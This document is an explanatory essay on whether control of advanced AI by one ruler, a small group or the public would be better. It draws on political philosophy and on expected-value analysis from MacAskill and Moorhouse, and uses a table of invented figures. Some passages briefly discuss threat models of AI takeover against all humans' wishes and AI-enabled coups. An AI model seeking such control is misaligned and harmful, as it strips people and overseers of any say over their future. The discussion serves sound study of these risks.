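# Control of advanced AI by one, by a few or by the public: how to rank the outcomes

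## One, few or many: what is being compared

Philosophers, political scientists and AI researchers compare futures in which one person, a small group or the public controls advanced AI, to judge which would be better. Control here means deciding what the most capable AI systems do. Advanced AI means AI that can do most economically and militarily important work at least as well as human experts, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The comparison matters because whoever directs such systems may hold more power than any past ruler if economies, armies and governments come to run on their work.

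Most of the comparison assumes obedient AI, meaning AI that does what its controller intends, whether or not the intention is good. Without that assumption, the comparison also includes AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control against the wishes of all humans.

### Power and office

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow from the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power in this sense depends on results rather than titles, which matters because an actor's formal office often doesn't match its actual power. Aristotle observed in *Politics* that a state can have a democratic constitution in law while its officials run it in an oligarchical spirit, and that the reverse can also happen. He thought this happened most often after a revolution, when the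 old laws stay in force but the revolutionaries hold power.

*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a modern version of the gap in an invented scenario. The US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. One company has only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block the company's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The president is still in office, but the executives now have most of the power, and they didn't have to break a law to get it.

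From here on, "power concentration" means a shift of effective decision-making power to one person or a small group, regardless of who formally holds that power.

### Three arrangements, and two kinds of broad control

Single-ruler control means that one person decides what the most powerful AI systems do and nobody can effectively overrule that person. Small-group control means that a few people, such as a council, a company's leadership or a ruling party's top body, decide jointly and answer to nobody outside the group. Broad control means that the public holds effective power over advanced AI.

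Broad control can mean either collective control or dispersed access. Under collective control, the public jointly directs shared AI systems through votes, representatives, assemblies or law. Under dispersed access, many people or organisations each direct their own powerful AI systems. Aristotle saw a similar ambiguity in Homer's line that the rule of many is not good. He could not tell whether Homer meant the many acting as one body or many individuals each ruling.

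Collective control and dispersed access can each exist without the other. A parliament might direct a single national AI project that only a few hundred engineers use. Or everyone might have a capable system at home while no assembly could control what those systems did in total. Access does not guarantee even a share of power. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its AI widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market is structured.

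Many disputes about "democratising" AI confuse dispersed access with collective control. The worry that cheap AI could help a lone attacker build a biological weapon counts against dispersed access, but little against a shared project under public direction. If voters are ignorant or easily led, that is a much stronger objection to collective control than to letting people run their own systems for their own ends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion as automatically safe, and argues that the results depend on accountability, whether people can contest decisions, and who has authority in practice.

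### What number leaves out

Counting rulers is a crude way to sort governments. Aristotle imagined a city of 1,300 people in which 1,000 are rich and shut the other 300, who are free but poor, out of government. The majority rules there, but nobody would call it a democracy. He concluded that oligarchy is rule by the rich, and that it is an accident that the rich are usually few. Counting is crude even if one rejects his account of class, because at least four other things vary along with the number of people in charge.

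Scope matters as well as the number of rulers, since a founder with total command of a company rules alone but over very little. 80,000 Hours notes that no country now earns more than a quarter of world GDP and that no company earns as much as 1%. It gives the example of Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion is about 0.6% of a world GDP of $110 trillion (and revenue overstates its share, since GDP counts only value added). So a few people who seized complete control of one government or one firm would still be far from making all the important decisions about the future.

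The outcomes also differ in exclusiveness, meaning whether anyone else commands comparable systems. A few companies already control much of the input to AI. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a count in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses buy through programming interfaces. But these companies are rivals, and each is subject to courts and regulators. Their market concentration is therefore not the same as small-group control, which requires that the few decide together and answer to nobody.

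Accountability is harder to measure than it looks because voters and governments constrain each other. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, voters control a government by limiting what it can do and still keep office. Those in power can also limit what voters can do, for instance by restricting speech, and AI tools may help the government more than they help voters. Finally, duration ranges from a term of office to lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically irreversible for a very long time.

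Income is also separate from power, though surveys of risk often combine the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a single category for the centralisation of power and the unfair distribution of benefits, and ties both to ownership of powerful AI or access to it. But 80,000 Hours points out that, if the powerful chose to allow it, AI might make nearly everyone richer than today's richest people while leaving them no say in anything.

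Stead and Hobbs combine several of these dimensions in their definition of extreme concentration. AI must let one actor or a small group acquire power, that actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Requiring them to use the power is questionable, because the definition would seem to exclude a ruler who has so far left everybody alone but could overrule them at any time.

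### Why AI changes an old question

In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) argued that revolutions can succeed, even though governments have always had far more weapons than rebels, because that superiority lasts only while soldiers and police obey. When they stop obeying, the weapons change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian Revolution. No government, she wrote, has ever rested on violence alone, and even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers. She allowed one exception, that "robot soldiers" might let one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased.

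In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend Arendt's passing remark about the army to the whole state. A state relies on its people for labour, taxes, military service and the officials who carry out its decisions. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this reliance pushed rulers towards more responsive government. For example, states had a reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they needed a motivated army.

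Rulers depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Workers can strike, soldiers desert, officials stall, taxpayers evade and, as a last resort, crowds revolt. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this check on government may matter more than elections, which are more visible, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

AI labour would gradually remove the state's dependence on its citizens. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could replace soldiers and police, and AI systems could draft, interpret and apply laws. This could happen without anyone trying to become a tyrant, because states compete with one another, machines cost less than clerks, and an AI official that works as intended doesn't take bribes or build its own faction.

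The power to refuse is the last that people lose. 80,000 Hours argues that once AI does all the economic and military work, people have no valuable labour to withhold and no force with which to compel anyone. Strikes would no longer stop anything, and there would be no conscripts to desert because machines would do the fighting. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with good enough surveillance could head off unrest before it put pressure on anyone. Parliaments and elections might continue, but with less and less effect on what the state does.

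The same reasoning applies inside the ruling group. Dictators have always needed generals, spies and ministers, any of whom might turn on them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, warns that a new ruler could replace even the closest allies with loyal AI systems. Stead and Hobbs call this "unitary leadership" and distinguish it from "human redundancy", in which everyone else loses leverage. If this is right, small-group control may tend to shrink towards control by one. But that would depend on how the group had set up control of its AI systems. If the systems act only with the joint consent of several members, those members are still necessary.

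The best evidence for the argument comes from rentier states, which live on oil or other external income and tax their people little. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show how a government that needs its citizens less can listen to them less. But rentier states still need human soldiers, police and officials, so they show only what happens when one kind of dependence weakens. Nobody has observed a state lose every kind at once. The extreme conclusion also requires nearly complete automation. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours concedes that partial automation could raise the value of human work for a time, if the tasks that only people can do became the bottleneck. People in those jobs would then have more leverage.

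Some forces also work against concentration of power. Competition between developers might spread similar systems widely, and the feedback from AI improving AI might be too weak to give anyone a lasting lead. Nearly everyone, including most of the people who are powerful now, stands to lose if a rival takes complete control, which gives them a reason to organise against it. 80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration far from certain but likely enough to be very concerning. That seems fair, because the argument for expecting concentration is logically strong but nobody has yet tested its premises.

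### Routes to concentration

80,000 Hours groups the ways a few people might gain such power into three categories: seizing power, dominating the economy, and eroding the public's ability to understand what is going on.

Seizing a government has never required many people to carry it out. The profile mentions a 1981 coup in Ghana carried out by ten soldiers. The coup also needed many others to acquiesce, at the time and afterwards, and AI might make their acquiescence unnecessary. Forethought thinks heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try to seize power, and that established democracies are also at risk.

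Economic dominance could arise without anyone seizing power. Roughly half of world GDP, about $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labour. If much of that went to the owners of AI instead, a government might get most of its revenue from a handful of companies and lose its self-interested reason to look after its citizens. In the extreme case, a country or company might outgrow the rest of the world combined, though 80,000 Hours lists demanding conditions for this. The leader would probably have to start with more than half of world output, keep its technology from spreading, and give up gains from trade.

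The erosion of public understanding is the least studied route. Secrecy around AI projects, change too fast for people to follow, AI advisers biased towards the firms that built them, and persuasion campaigns would all contribute to it. 80,000 Hours doubts that this erosion would concentrate power on its own. It would make the other routes easier, because people who do not see what is happening do not organise against it. The routes also reinforce one another, since wealth buys political influence and whoever has captured a government can direct money and information.

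The drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe differs from this picture in that nobody has to plot it, and it might not end with a few people in power. Power could pass from people in general to institutions that AI systems run and no person controls.

### Plato's and Aristotle's rankings

Greek philosophers ranked rule by one, by few and by many, assuming that rulers need subjects. The two best-known rankings both depend on something besides the number of rulers.

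Plato's *Statesman* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925) divides rule by one, by a few and by many according to whether each keeps to law, which makes six forms. Monarchy is the best of the six under good written laws and the hardest to live under without law. Rule by the many can do little good or harm because it splits power into small shares, so it is the worst of the lawful forms and the best of the lawless ones. Rule by the few is in the middle in both groups. A seventh form, rule by someone with true knowledge of statesmanship, stands apart from the others "as God is set apart from men".

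Plato claims that concentrating power makes the best outcomes better and the worst outcomes worse, and that law determines which a society gets. For AI, his praise of monarchy therefore gives little support to a would-be sole ruler. Under single-ruler control, as defined above, nobody can effectively overrule the person in charge, so the law binds that person only as long as he or she chooses to obey it. That looks much more like Plato's worst form of government than his best, unless the ruler is the godlike one of his seventh form. His reason for calling the many weak may not apply to AI either, because a public that jointly directed a vast AI workforce could do great good or great harm.

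Aristotle contrasts three true forms of government (kingly rule, aristocracy and constitutional government) with three corrupt ones, in which the rulers serve their own interest. He ranks tyranny as the worst of the corrupt forms because it corrupts the best of the true ones. He considers oligarchy little better, and democracy, by which he means rule by the free and poor majority, the most tolerable. Plato ranks lawless states in the same order. But Aristotle objects to an earlier writer, evidently Plato, who spoke as if an oligarchy or a democracy could be good. Aristotle considers all the corrupt forms defective, and thinks one oligarchy can only be less bad than another.

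Aristotle opposed unlimited majority rule. He wrote that when the assembly's decrees override the law, the people become a monarch made up of many persons and grow despotic, and demagogues take the place of a tyrant's flatterers. On that view, collective control needs legal limits as much as a king's rule does.

There are four competing views on how to rank control of advanced AI by one, by a few or by the public. The first is that people are entitled to a share in the decisions that govern their lives, so concentrated control wrongs them even if the ruler is kind. The second is that, because people disagree about morality, a future in which people with different values bargain with one another will probably turn out better than one built to a single plan. The third is that concentrated control is bad but may be the lesser evil if the alternative is a reckless race, a war between great powers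 or weapons of mass destruction in many hands. The fourth is that the number of rulers matters less than who they are and how they came to rule.

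## Criteria for ranking the outcomes

Two people could agree on how a sole ruler, a council and the public would each use advanced AI and still disagree about who should control it, because one might care most about how good the far future could become and the other about the chance of a massacre. Writers on the subject use at least seven criteria, and an arrangement can do well on some and badly on others.

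### What each criterion measures

The broadest criterion is the expected value of the long-term future. To calculate it, one lists the ways the future might go under an arrangement, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds the results. This requires a scale of value, which *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines using gambles. The scale sets human extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means about as good as things would get in the luckiest one case in 10,000. A guaranteed future has a value of 0.3 if it is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

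In *Better Futures*, the collection that contains *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) uses this scale to compare ensuring survival with improving the future if we survive. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Removing every threat to survival would then add 2% of that value (20% × 10%), while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%). MacAskill says his own views are close to these figures, though he is less sure that anyone can do much to improve the long-term future. If he is right about the figures, a bad choice of who directs advanced AI could lose much of the best feasible value even if everybody survives.

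Other writers look first at the probability of atrocity or vast suffering. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what a small group can do with unchecked power. Someone might treat avoiding such outcomes as more important than almost anything else, or might only give them extra weight when calculating expected value. MacAskill provisionally estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. He still suspects that pursuing better futures should usually take priority over preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, partly because he expects people to miss chances to do good more often than they create bads.

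The welfare of people now alive is a much narrower measure. It will appeal to anyone who accepts the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality favours making people happy but is indifferent about making happy people. *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, notes that if the slogan is correct, it doesn't matter morally whether happy future generations ever exist. The book quickly dismisses this idea. Someone who rejects the slogan might still favour the measure because they think people have special obligations to their contemporaries. On this measure, a ruler who kept everyone now alive rich and comfortable for life would score well, whatever happened in later centuries.

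Some writers instead judge an arrangement by how likely it is to produce a near-best future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill define as one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future. Used alone, this criterion counts a mediocre future the same as a horrific one. In an online question-and-answer session, the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that the strategy with the best chance of a great future might be to centralise power massively and hope that whoever holds it decides well, which could do a lot of harm if they decide badly. He therefore treats the chance of a great future as a rule of thumb for finding high expected value, not as an alternative to it. A reader in the thread added a point from the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, that moving towards the nearest good society may mean moving away from the best one.

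If nobody yet knows what the best futures look like, it matters how much room people will have to correct their mistakes. MacAskill thinks committing now to any particular vision would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for what he calls "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future. In a viatopia the risk of existential catastrophe is very low, many moral outlooks flourish, many futures remain open, and people think carefully before major decisions. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or Victorians as permanent policy. It also grants that a ruler who cared about finding out what is right might reflect more than society would by default, though from a narrow range of experience. How reversible each arrangement would be is a separate factual question.

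Diversity of ways of life can count for its own sake or for what it leads to. MacAskill has proposed "saturationism", on which welfare is the main source of value but stops adding to the total once enough similar lives exist. A future with trillions of copies of one perfected life would then no longer be the best. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* replies that saturationism has the order wrong, because value arises only where there is variety, and that no theorist can derive the best future in advance. The difference affects how to judge a sole ruler. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce could create a wide variety of lives by decree, which might satisfy saturationism but not somebody who thinks people have to discover good lives by trying them.

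The remaining criterion covers political values that matter regardless of the results, such as freedom from domination (not being subject to another's power to interfere at will) and legitimacy (the right to hold power). MacAskill deliberately leaves aside whether a great future must come about by a just or legitimate process. People who think it must can count the lack of a say as a loss and weigh it against gains in an expected-value calculation. Alternatively, they can regard it as a wrong that no gain makes up for, in which case it doesn't fit into such a calculation.

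### Outcomes once reached, and policies

Any of these criteria can be used to rank outcomes or to rank policies that make those outcomes more or less likely. Ranking outcomes means assuming that each arrangement is already in place and comparing how things would go from there. The ranking of policies can differ, because it also depends on how likely each policy is to succeed and what happens if it fails.

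In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) supposes that either a human or an AI system has already taken over the world and asks which would be worse. The right comparison is then between the kind of person who would seize the world and the kind of AI system that would, rather than between an average person and an average system. Davidson tentatively leans towards thinking that the human would be worse, partly because people are more prone to sadism and revenge. In a comment on the forum copy of the paper, one reader recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded the opposite. Neither ranking is enough to decide how much effort to spend on preventing each kind of takeover, because that also depends on how likely each is and how far the effort would change that likelihood.

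80,000 Hours gives several examples of policies against concentration of power that might backfire. Stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Loud warnings about concentration could lead people to grab power because they expect others to. Policies in favour of concentration could also backfire. Having only one AI developer would end the race between developers, but the contest to become that developer might be fiercer than that race.

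### A worked example with invented numbers

The probabilities and values in this example are invented only to show how the criteria interact. Suppose every future is great, mediocre or horrific. Extinction is worth 0, a great future 100 and a mediocre one 20, so a guaranteed mediocre future is as good as a 20% chance of a great one and an 80% chance of extinction. A horrific future is worth −100 in the first version of the example and −300 in the second.

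| Who controls advanced AI (invented figures) | Great (100) | Mediocre (20) | Horrific | Expected value, horrific = −100 | Expected value, horrific = −300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ruler | 35% | 55% | 10% | 36 | 16 |
| Small group | 25% | 71% | 4% | 35.2 | 27.2 |
| Public | 15% | 84% | 1% | 30.8 | 28.8 |

The probabilities are based on Plato's idea that concentrating power makes both the best and the worst results more likely. With the horrific future valued at −100, the single ruler's expected value is 0.35 × 100 + 0.55 × 20 − 0.10 × 100 = 36. That is less than a point above the small group's and 5.2 points above the public's. With the horrific future at −300, the order reverses, so the public ranks first and the single ruler last. The small group ranks first when the horrific future is valued between about −113 and about −247.

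The two columns differ only in the judgement of how bad the horrific future is, and gambles help to make that judgement concrete. At −100, an even chance of a great or a horrific future is as good as extinction. At −300, the great future has to be three times as likely as the horrific one for the gamble to be as good as extinction. If the horrific future contained as much suffering as the great one contained happiness, MacAskill's weights of 4 to 10 would put its value between −400 and −1,000. At −1,000, the public scores 21.8, the small group −0.8 and the single ruler −54.

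Ranking by worst case gives a different result again. The worst possible outcome is the same horrific future under all three arrangements, so they tie under a strict worst-case rule. If the tie is broken by how likely that future is, the public comes first (1%), then the small group (4%), then the single ruler (10%). Ranking by the chance of a great future reverses this order, with the single ruler at 35%, the small group at 25% and the public at 15%. Both orders stay the same whether the horrific future is worth −100 or −300, but only because neither ranking takes into account how bad that future is.

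Political values can change the order without any change to the probabilities. Take the −100 column, where the single ruler leads, and suppose that having no say over AI costs people something even when the ruler treats them well. If that loss is worth more than 5.2 points under both the single ruler and the small group, the public moves into first place. (This assumes that the scores of 100, 20 and −100 don't already include the loss. Otherwise the deduction would count it twice.)

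The same table shows how a ranking of policies can differ from a ranking of outcomes. If the horrific future is valued at −300, public control is the best arrangement to live under. But suppose a campaign for public control has a 60% chance of success, and failure starts a scramble that one person wins. The campaign is then worth 0.6 × 28.8 + 0.4 × 16, or about 23.7, while a deal that reliably put a small group in charge would be worth 27.2. The campaign would be the better policy only if its chance of success were above 87.5%.

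### How good is a mediocre future?

The value of 20 for a mediocre future matters as much as the value of the horrific one. Suppose that prosperity without political power is nearly as good as the best future and is worth 90, with the horrific future back at −100. The public then scores 89.6, the small group 84.9 and the single ruler 74.5, and avoiding horror decides the ranking. Moving from a single ruler to the public lowers the chance of a great future by 20 percentage points, but this reduces the score by only 2 because the mediocre future is almost as good. The move also replaces a 9 percentage point chance of horror with prosperity, which raises the score by 17.1.

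If nearly all value lies in rare excellent futures and a mediocre one is worth only 1, moving from a single ruler to the public loses 19.8 and gains 9.1. The single ruler then comes first with about 25.6, ahead of the small group at 21.7 and the public at 14.8. With the horrific future at −100, the single ruler leads whenever the mediocre future is worth less than 25, and the public leads whenever it is worth more than about 54. But a low value for the mediocre future is not enough by itself to favour the single ruler. If the mediocre future is worth 1 and the horrific one −300, the small group leads and the single ruler comes last.

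*No Easy Eutopia* is the fullest argument for setting the middle value low. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily, do almost anything they like short of harming others, and share a restored Earth with animals that hardly suffer. They argue that even this future could lose most of the value that was possible. It might treat digital minds as property when they have moral claims of their own, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or stay small. Its citizens might never notice the loss. Most people since the rise of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or something comparable, and often even the victims didn't find the wrong obvious.

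One serious flaw can do this much damage if value works like a product of several factors rather than a sum. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. Even a future better than 99.9% of the others reaches just 0.48. This toy model treats the factors as independent, but a society that thought carefully about digital minds would probably think carefully about other things too, which would make excellent futures more common than the model implies. The model also excludes horrific futures, because neither the factors nor their product can fall below 0. It therefore can't be used to assess the trade-off between excellence and horror that is central to the worked example.

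They argue more systematically by considering what a theory of value would have to look like for common-sense utopia to count as even mostly great. Common-sense utopia can't count as mostly great if value grows in proportion to the resources that a civilisation uses well. Humanity could in principle affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Putting a ceiling on value doesn't solve this problem if the ceiling applies to the whole universe and the universe contains many other civilisations, because humanity's share is then so small that value still rises almost in proportion to it.

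The ceiling therefore has to apply to the difference that humanity makes, and the result depends on how one counts bad things. If one totals the good and the bad separately, each with its own ceiling, even a tiny share of bad things can cancel at least half the value of everything good. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars that devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things would contain a whole star system of them, which is enough to do this. If one subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, common-sense utopia does count as mostly great. But a vast future whose goods and bads exactly cancel, and which is therefore no better than extinction, would also become mostly great if one happy solar system were added. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that implausible and conclude that most reasonable theories are "fussy", meaning they count only a narrow range of futures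 as mostly great.

The opposing view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "easygoing liberalism", is that people should get to live the lives they want. On this view, abundance and freedom are enough for a mostly great future, and a civilisation that leaves distant galaxies alone has wasted nothing. A good argument for this view comes from gambles. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this seems fanatical, and they point out that someone can rate a gamble as better and still think it wrong to take. But a liberal can object to the rating itself. Every theory Moorhouse and MacAskill consider has some strange consequence, and a person may reasonably be more confident that common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future than that any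 of these theories is true.

That reply seems strong enough to keep the question open. *No Easy Eutopia* argues by elimination, so its argument is only as strong as the objections to the theories it rules out. Moorhouse himself warns in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* against picturing a low-scoring future as hollow, since its joy and freedom would be real.

Neither view by itself determines who should rule. Easygoing liberals ask for freedom as well as abundance, so they need not give a high score to a prosperous population that one person can overrule at any time. A fussy theory of value favours a single ruler only if a single ruler is more likely to reach an excellent future. *No Easy Eutopia* gives no evidence for that, and it lists control of space by "a tiny number of hands" among the ways the future could go wrong.

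### When the criteria conflict

Some conflicts disappear because one arrangement dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. When results are uncertain, one arrangement dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. No arrangement in the worked example dominates another. For example, the single ruler is more likely than the public to reach a great future (35% against 15%) but less likely to reach at least a mediocre one (90% against 99%).

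That would change if the public's chance of a great future rose to 35% while its chance of horror stayed at 1%. Public control would then dominate single-ruler control, and people could rank the two without agreeing on how bad horror is or how good mediocrity is. So it matters a great deal whether moral disagreement and bargaining make great futures more likely. Moorhouse thinks that in practice power concentration looks bad both for people who aim at truly great futures and for those who want modest improvements on what would happen anyway, in which case two of the main criteria count against it.

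Where no arrangement dominates, one can weight the competing moral views by how likely each is to be correct. Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely to be correct, one valuing the horrific future at −100 and the other at −300. The small group then has the highest average value, at 31.2, compared with 29.8 for the public and 26 for the single ruler, even though neither view ranks the small group first.

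Averaging the two views requires a common scale, and there is no neutral way to choose one. The averages above assume that a great future has the same value on both views, which differ only about how bad horror is. One could just as well assume that horror is equally bad on both views, and that the great and mediocre futures are worth only a third as much on the second view as on the first. The small group still comes first, with 22.1, but the single ruler (20.7) now scores slightly higher than the public (20.2).

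Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which the better option depends on the scale used to compare theories of value. A cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with 5% each for a near-best future and extinction. A bold option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They give equal credence to three theories, on which value has no limits, only an upper limit, or both upper and lower limits. If the distance from extinction to the best feasible future is the same on every theory, the cautious option wins easily and the bold one is far worse than extinction. If each theory's values have the same statistical spread, the cautious option wins narrowly. If one compares the theories in pairs and lines them up wherever they seem to agree, the bold option wins by a wide margin.

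Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the extinction-to-best scale because it makes ethics depend on astronomy in an odd way. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under the extinction-to-best scale, anyone who learned this should have cut the unlimited theory's influence on choices of a known size to less than a billionth of what it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which scale is right, but they think the more plausible ones give unlimited theories more influence when every option is better than extinction. That condition excludes choices in which a horrific future is a real possibility.

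The alternative is to accept a partial ranking, which places some options above others and leaves some pairs unranked. Expected-value reasoning usually assumes that for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. This is "a very substantive assumption", according to a footnote in MacAskill's collection, and it conflicts with some moral views. A partial ranking can still be useful. Suppose someone is sure that the value of the horrific future is between −200 and −300 but can't be more precise. Given the invented probabilities, a single ruler ranks last at every value in that range, while a small group ranks first near −200 and the public ranks first near −300. This person couldn't choose between a small group and the public but would have a firm reason to oppose a single ruler.

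## The case for broad control from justice and legitimacy

If people are entitled to a say in how they are governed, a ruler could make everyone rich and still wrong them. To separate this claim from the worry that rulers turn cruel, suppose that one woman directs the most powerful AI systems and nobody can overrule her. Her AI workforce gives everyone a comfortable income, excellent medicine and as much leisure as they want. People can say what they like, including that she should step down. She won't, but neither she nor the successors she picks will ever turn cruel. Any remaining complaint must be about the arrangement itself, because she does nothing harmful with her power.

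### Domination and the kindly master

In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, the philosopher Philip Pettit explained that for the Romans, having a master was what made a person unfree. They illustrated this with a slave whose master was kind and gentle. The slave might do as he pleased all his life, but only because his master let him. Applied to advanced AI, the argument runs as follows:

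1. One agent dominates another by having the power to interfere at will in the other's important choices, even if the agent never uses that power.
2. Domination makes people unfree, and they are entitled to protection from it.
3. A sole ruler of the most powerful AI systems can interfere at will in everyone's important choices.
4. So a sole ruler wrongs everyone, however kind the ruler is.

Interference, as Pettit (2026) uses the term in *Domination and Subordination*, includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it and credibly threatening to do any of these. He gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. She has latitude but not freedom, because she speaks only with the employer's permission. Free speech in the test case also depends on permission.

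Pettit argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that power over people can limit their freedom even when it is not used. He extends Isaiah Berlin's argument against the view, found in Hobbes, that people are unfree only when something stops them from doing what they want. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. He concluded that a free person needs every door to be open, not only the door he happens to push. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut the doors at will, because he thinks a person's freedom should not depend on what they happen to want or on what somebody else wants them to do.

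One objection is that this kind of power is everywhere. In any democracy, enough citizens could gang up on a neighbour, so the first premise seems to imply that nobody has ever been free. Pettit holds that people need adequate rather than absolute protection. Their protection is adequate when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social norms sometimes achieve this because powerful people dislike disgrace and ostracism.

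That reply doesn't help the kind ruler much. She needs nobody's cooperation, so she would lose little besides company if others ostracized her. She might instead build AI systems that refuse to violate anyone's liberties, even on her orders. If she couldn't undo this, she would no longer dominate people in those respects, but she would also have given up part of her sole control.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, makes a different objection in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He argues that removing every possibility of interference is neither possible nor desirable. He takes liberty to be protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. A ruler who was certain never to interfere wrongly would take away very little liberty in this sense. But real subjects could never be certain of that, so they would still have a complaint about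 the risk.

Democratic states coerce people through taxes and police. Pettit (2012) argues in *On the People's Terms* that the more equally citizens share control over those in power, the less this coercion dominates them. His argument therefore supports collective control of AI more directly than dispersed access. If everyone had powerful systems but no common law, the people with the best systems could dominate the rest.

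### Equal standing

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that the deeper problem is inferiority. As Pettit presents his view, it leads to this argument:

1. Everyone has a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy.
2. A person stands beneath another who has power over them, more power than they have over third parties, or higher status for no good reason, provided that the people involved register the difference.
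3. A sole ruler of advanced AI has power over everyone and far more power than anyone else, and everyone knows it.
4. So everyone has a complaint against the arrangement, however well the ruler treats them.

Abundance doesn't resolve this complaint and might make it worse. People can acknowledge their inferiority by fearing a ruler's power or by being grateful that she doesn't use it. A population that thanks its ruler every day for leaving it alone is therefore showing the deference Kolodny objects to.

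A weakness of the second premise is that inferiority depends on what people think and feel. Pettit points out that the stronger party could presumably end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse the power, and the weaker party by refusing to submit. Secret rule is an even harder case for the premise. In the scenario from 80,000 Hours, company executives steer a government council through its AI systems, and citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the company's merger hear persuasive arguments that it serves the national interest. They don't know that anyone is ruling them, so it is hard to say that they register a superior. Pettit's argument fits this case better, because people can be dominated without knowing it, and misleading them about their options is already interference. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power can be objectionable in its own right, but he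 considers inferiority the more serious wrong.

Thomas Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without relying on people's feelings about rank. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that a just society must treat people as equals in a way that they can see for themselves. People disagree about what justice requires, and everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour the interests they know best. Giving each person an equal say publicly respects them all despite these disagreements and biases. The kind ruler may weigh everybody's welfare equally, but her subjects cannot check that she does, and she treats her own judgement as the only one that counts.

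She might reply that her judgement is better because she has superintelligent advisers. That could be true of factual questions, but people also disagree about what counts as a good life and a fair share, and about who is wise enough to decide. Lazar (2024) makes the related point in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that anyone who takes it upon themselves to settle such disputes disrespects other people's equal ability to judge them.

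### Legitimacy and public justification

Lazar's own argument is about what gives anyone the right to govern. To govern, in his sense, is to decide on the norms of a community, put them into practice and, if necessary, enforce them. His argument, applied to a sole ruler, goes like this:

1. Governing power needs to serve justified ends, follow proper procedures and belong to people whom the community has authorised.
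2. Proper procedures include ways for the community to hold those in power to account and replace them, and authorisation is something that the community can withdraw.
3. Nobody can hold a sole ruler to account, replace her or withdraw her authority.
4. So she has no right to govern, however good her ends are.

The kind ruler meets the standard for ends because the example assumes that her ends are good. She could also meet some of the standards for procedure by publishing her rules, applying them consistently and hearing appeals. Lazar's real example of good ends and procedures without authority is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He finds its decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but the company decided to create it, and the people it governs never authorised it.

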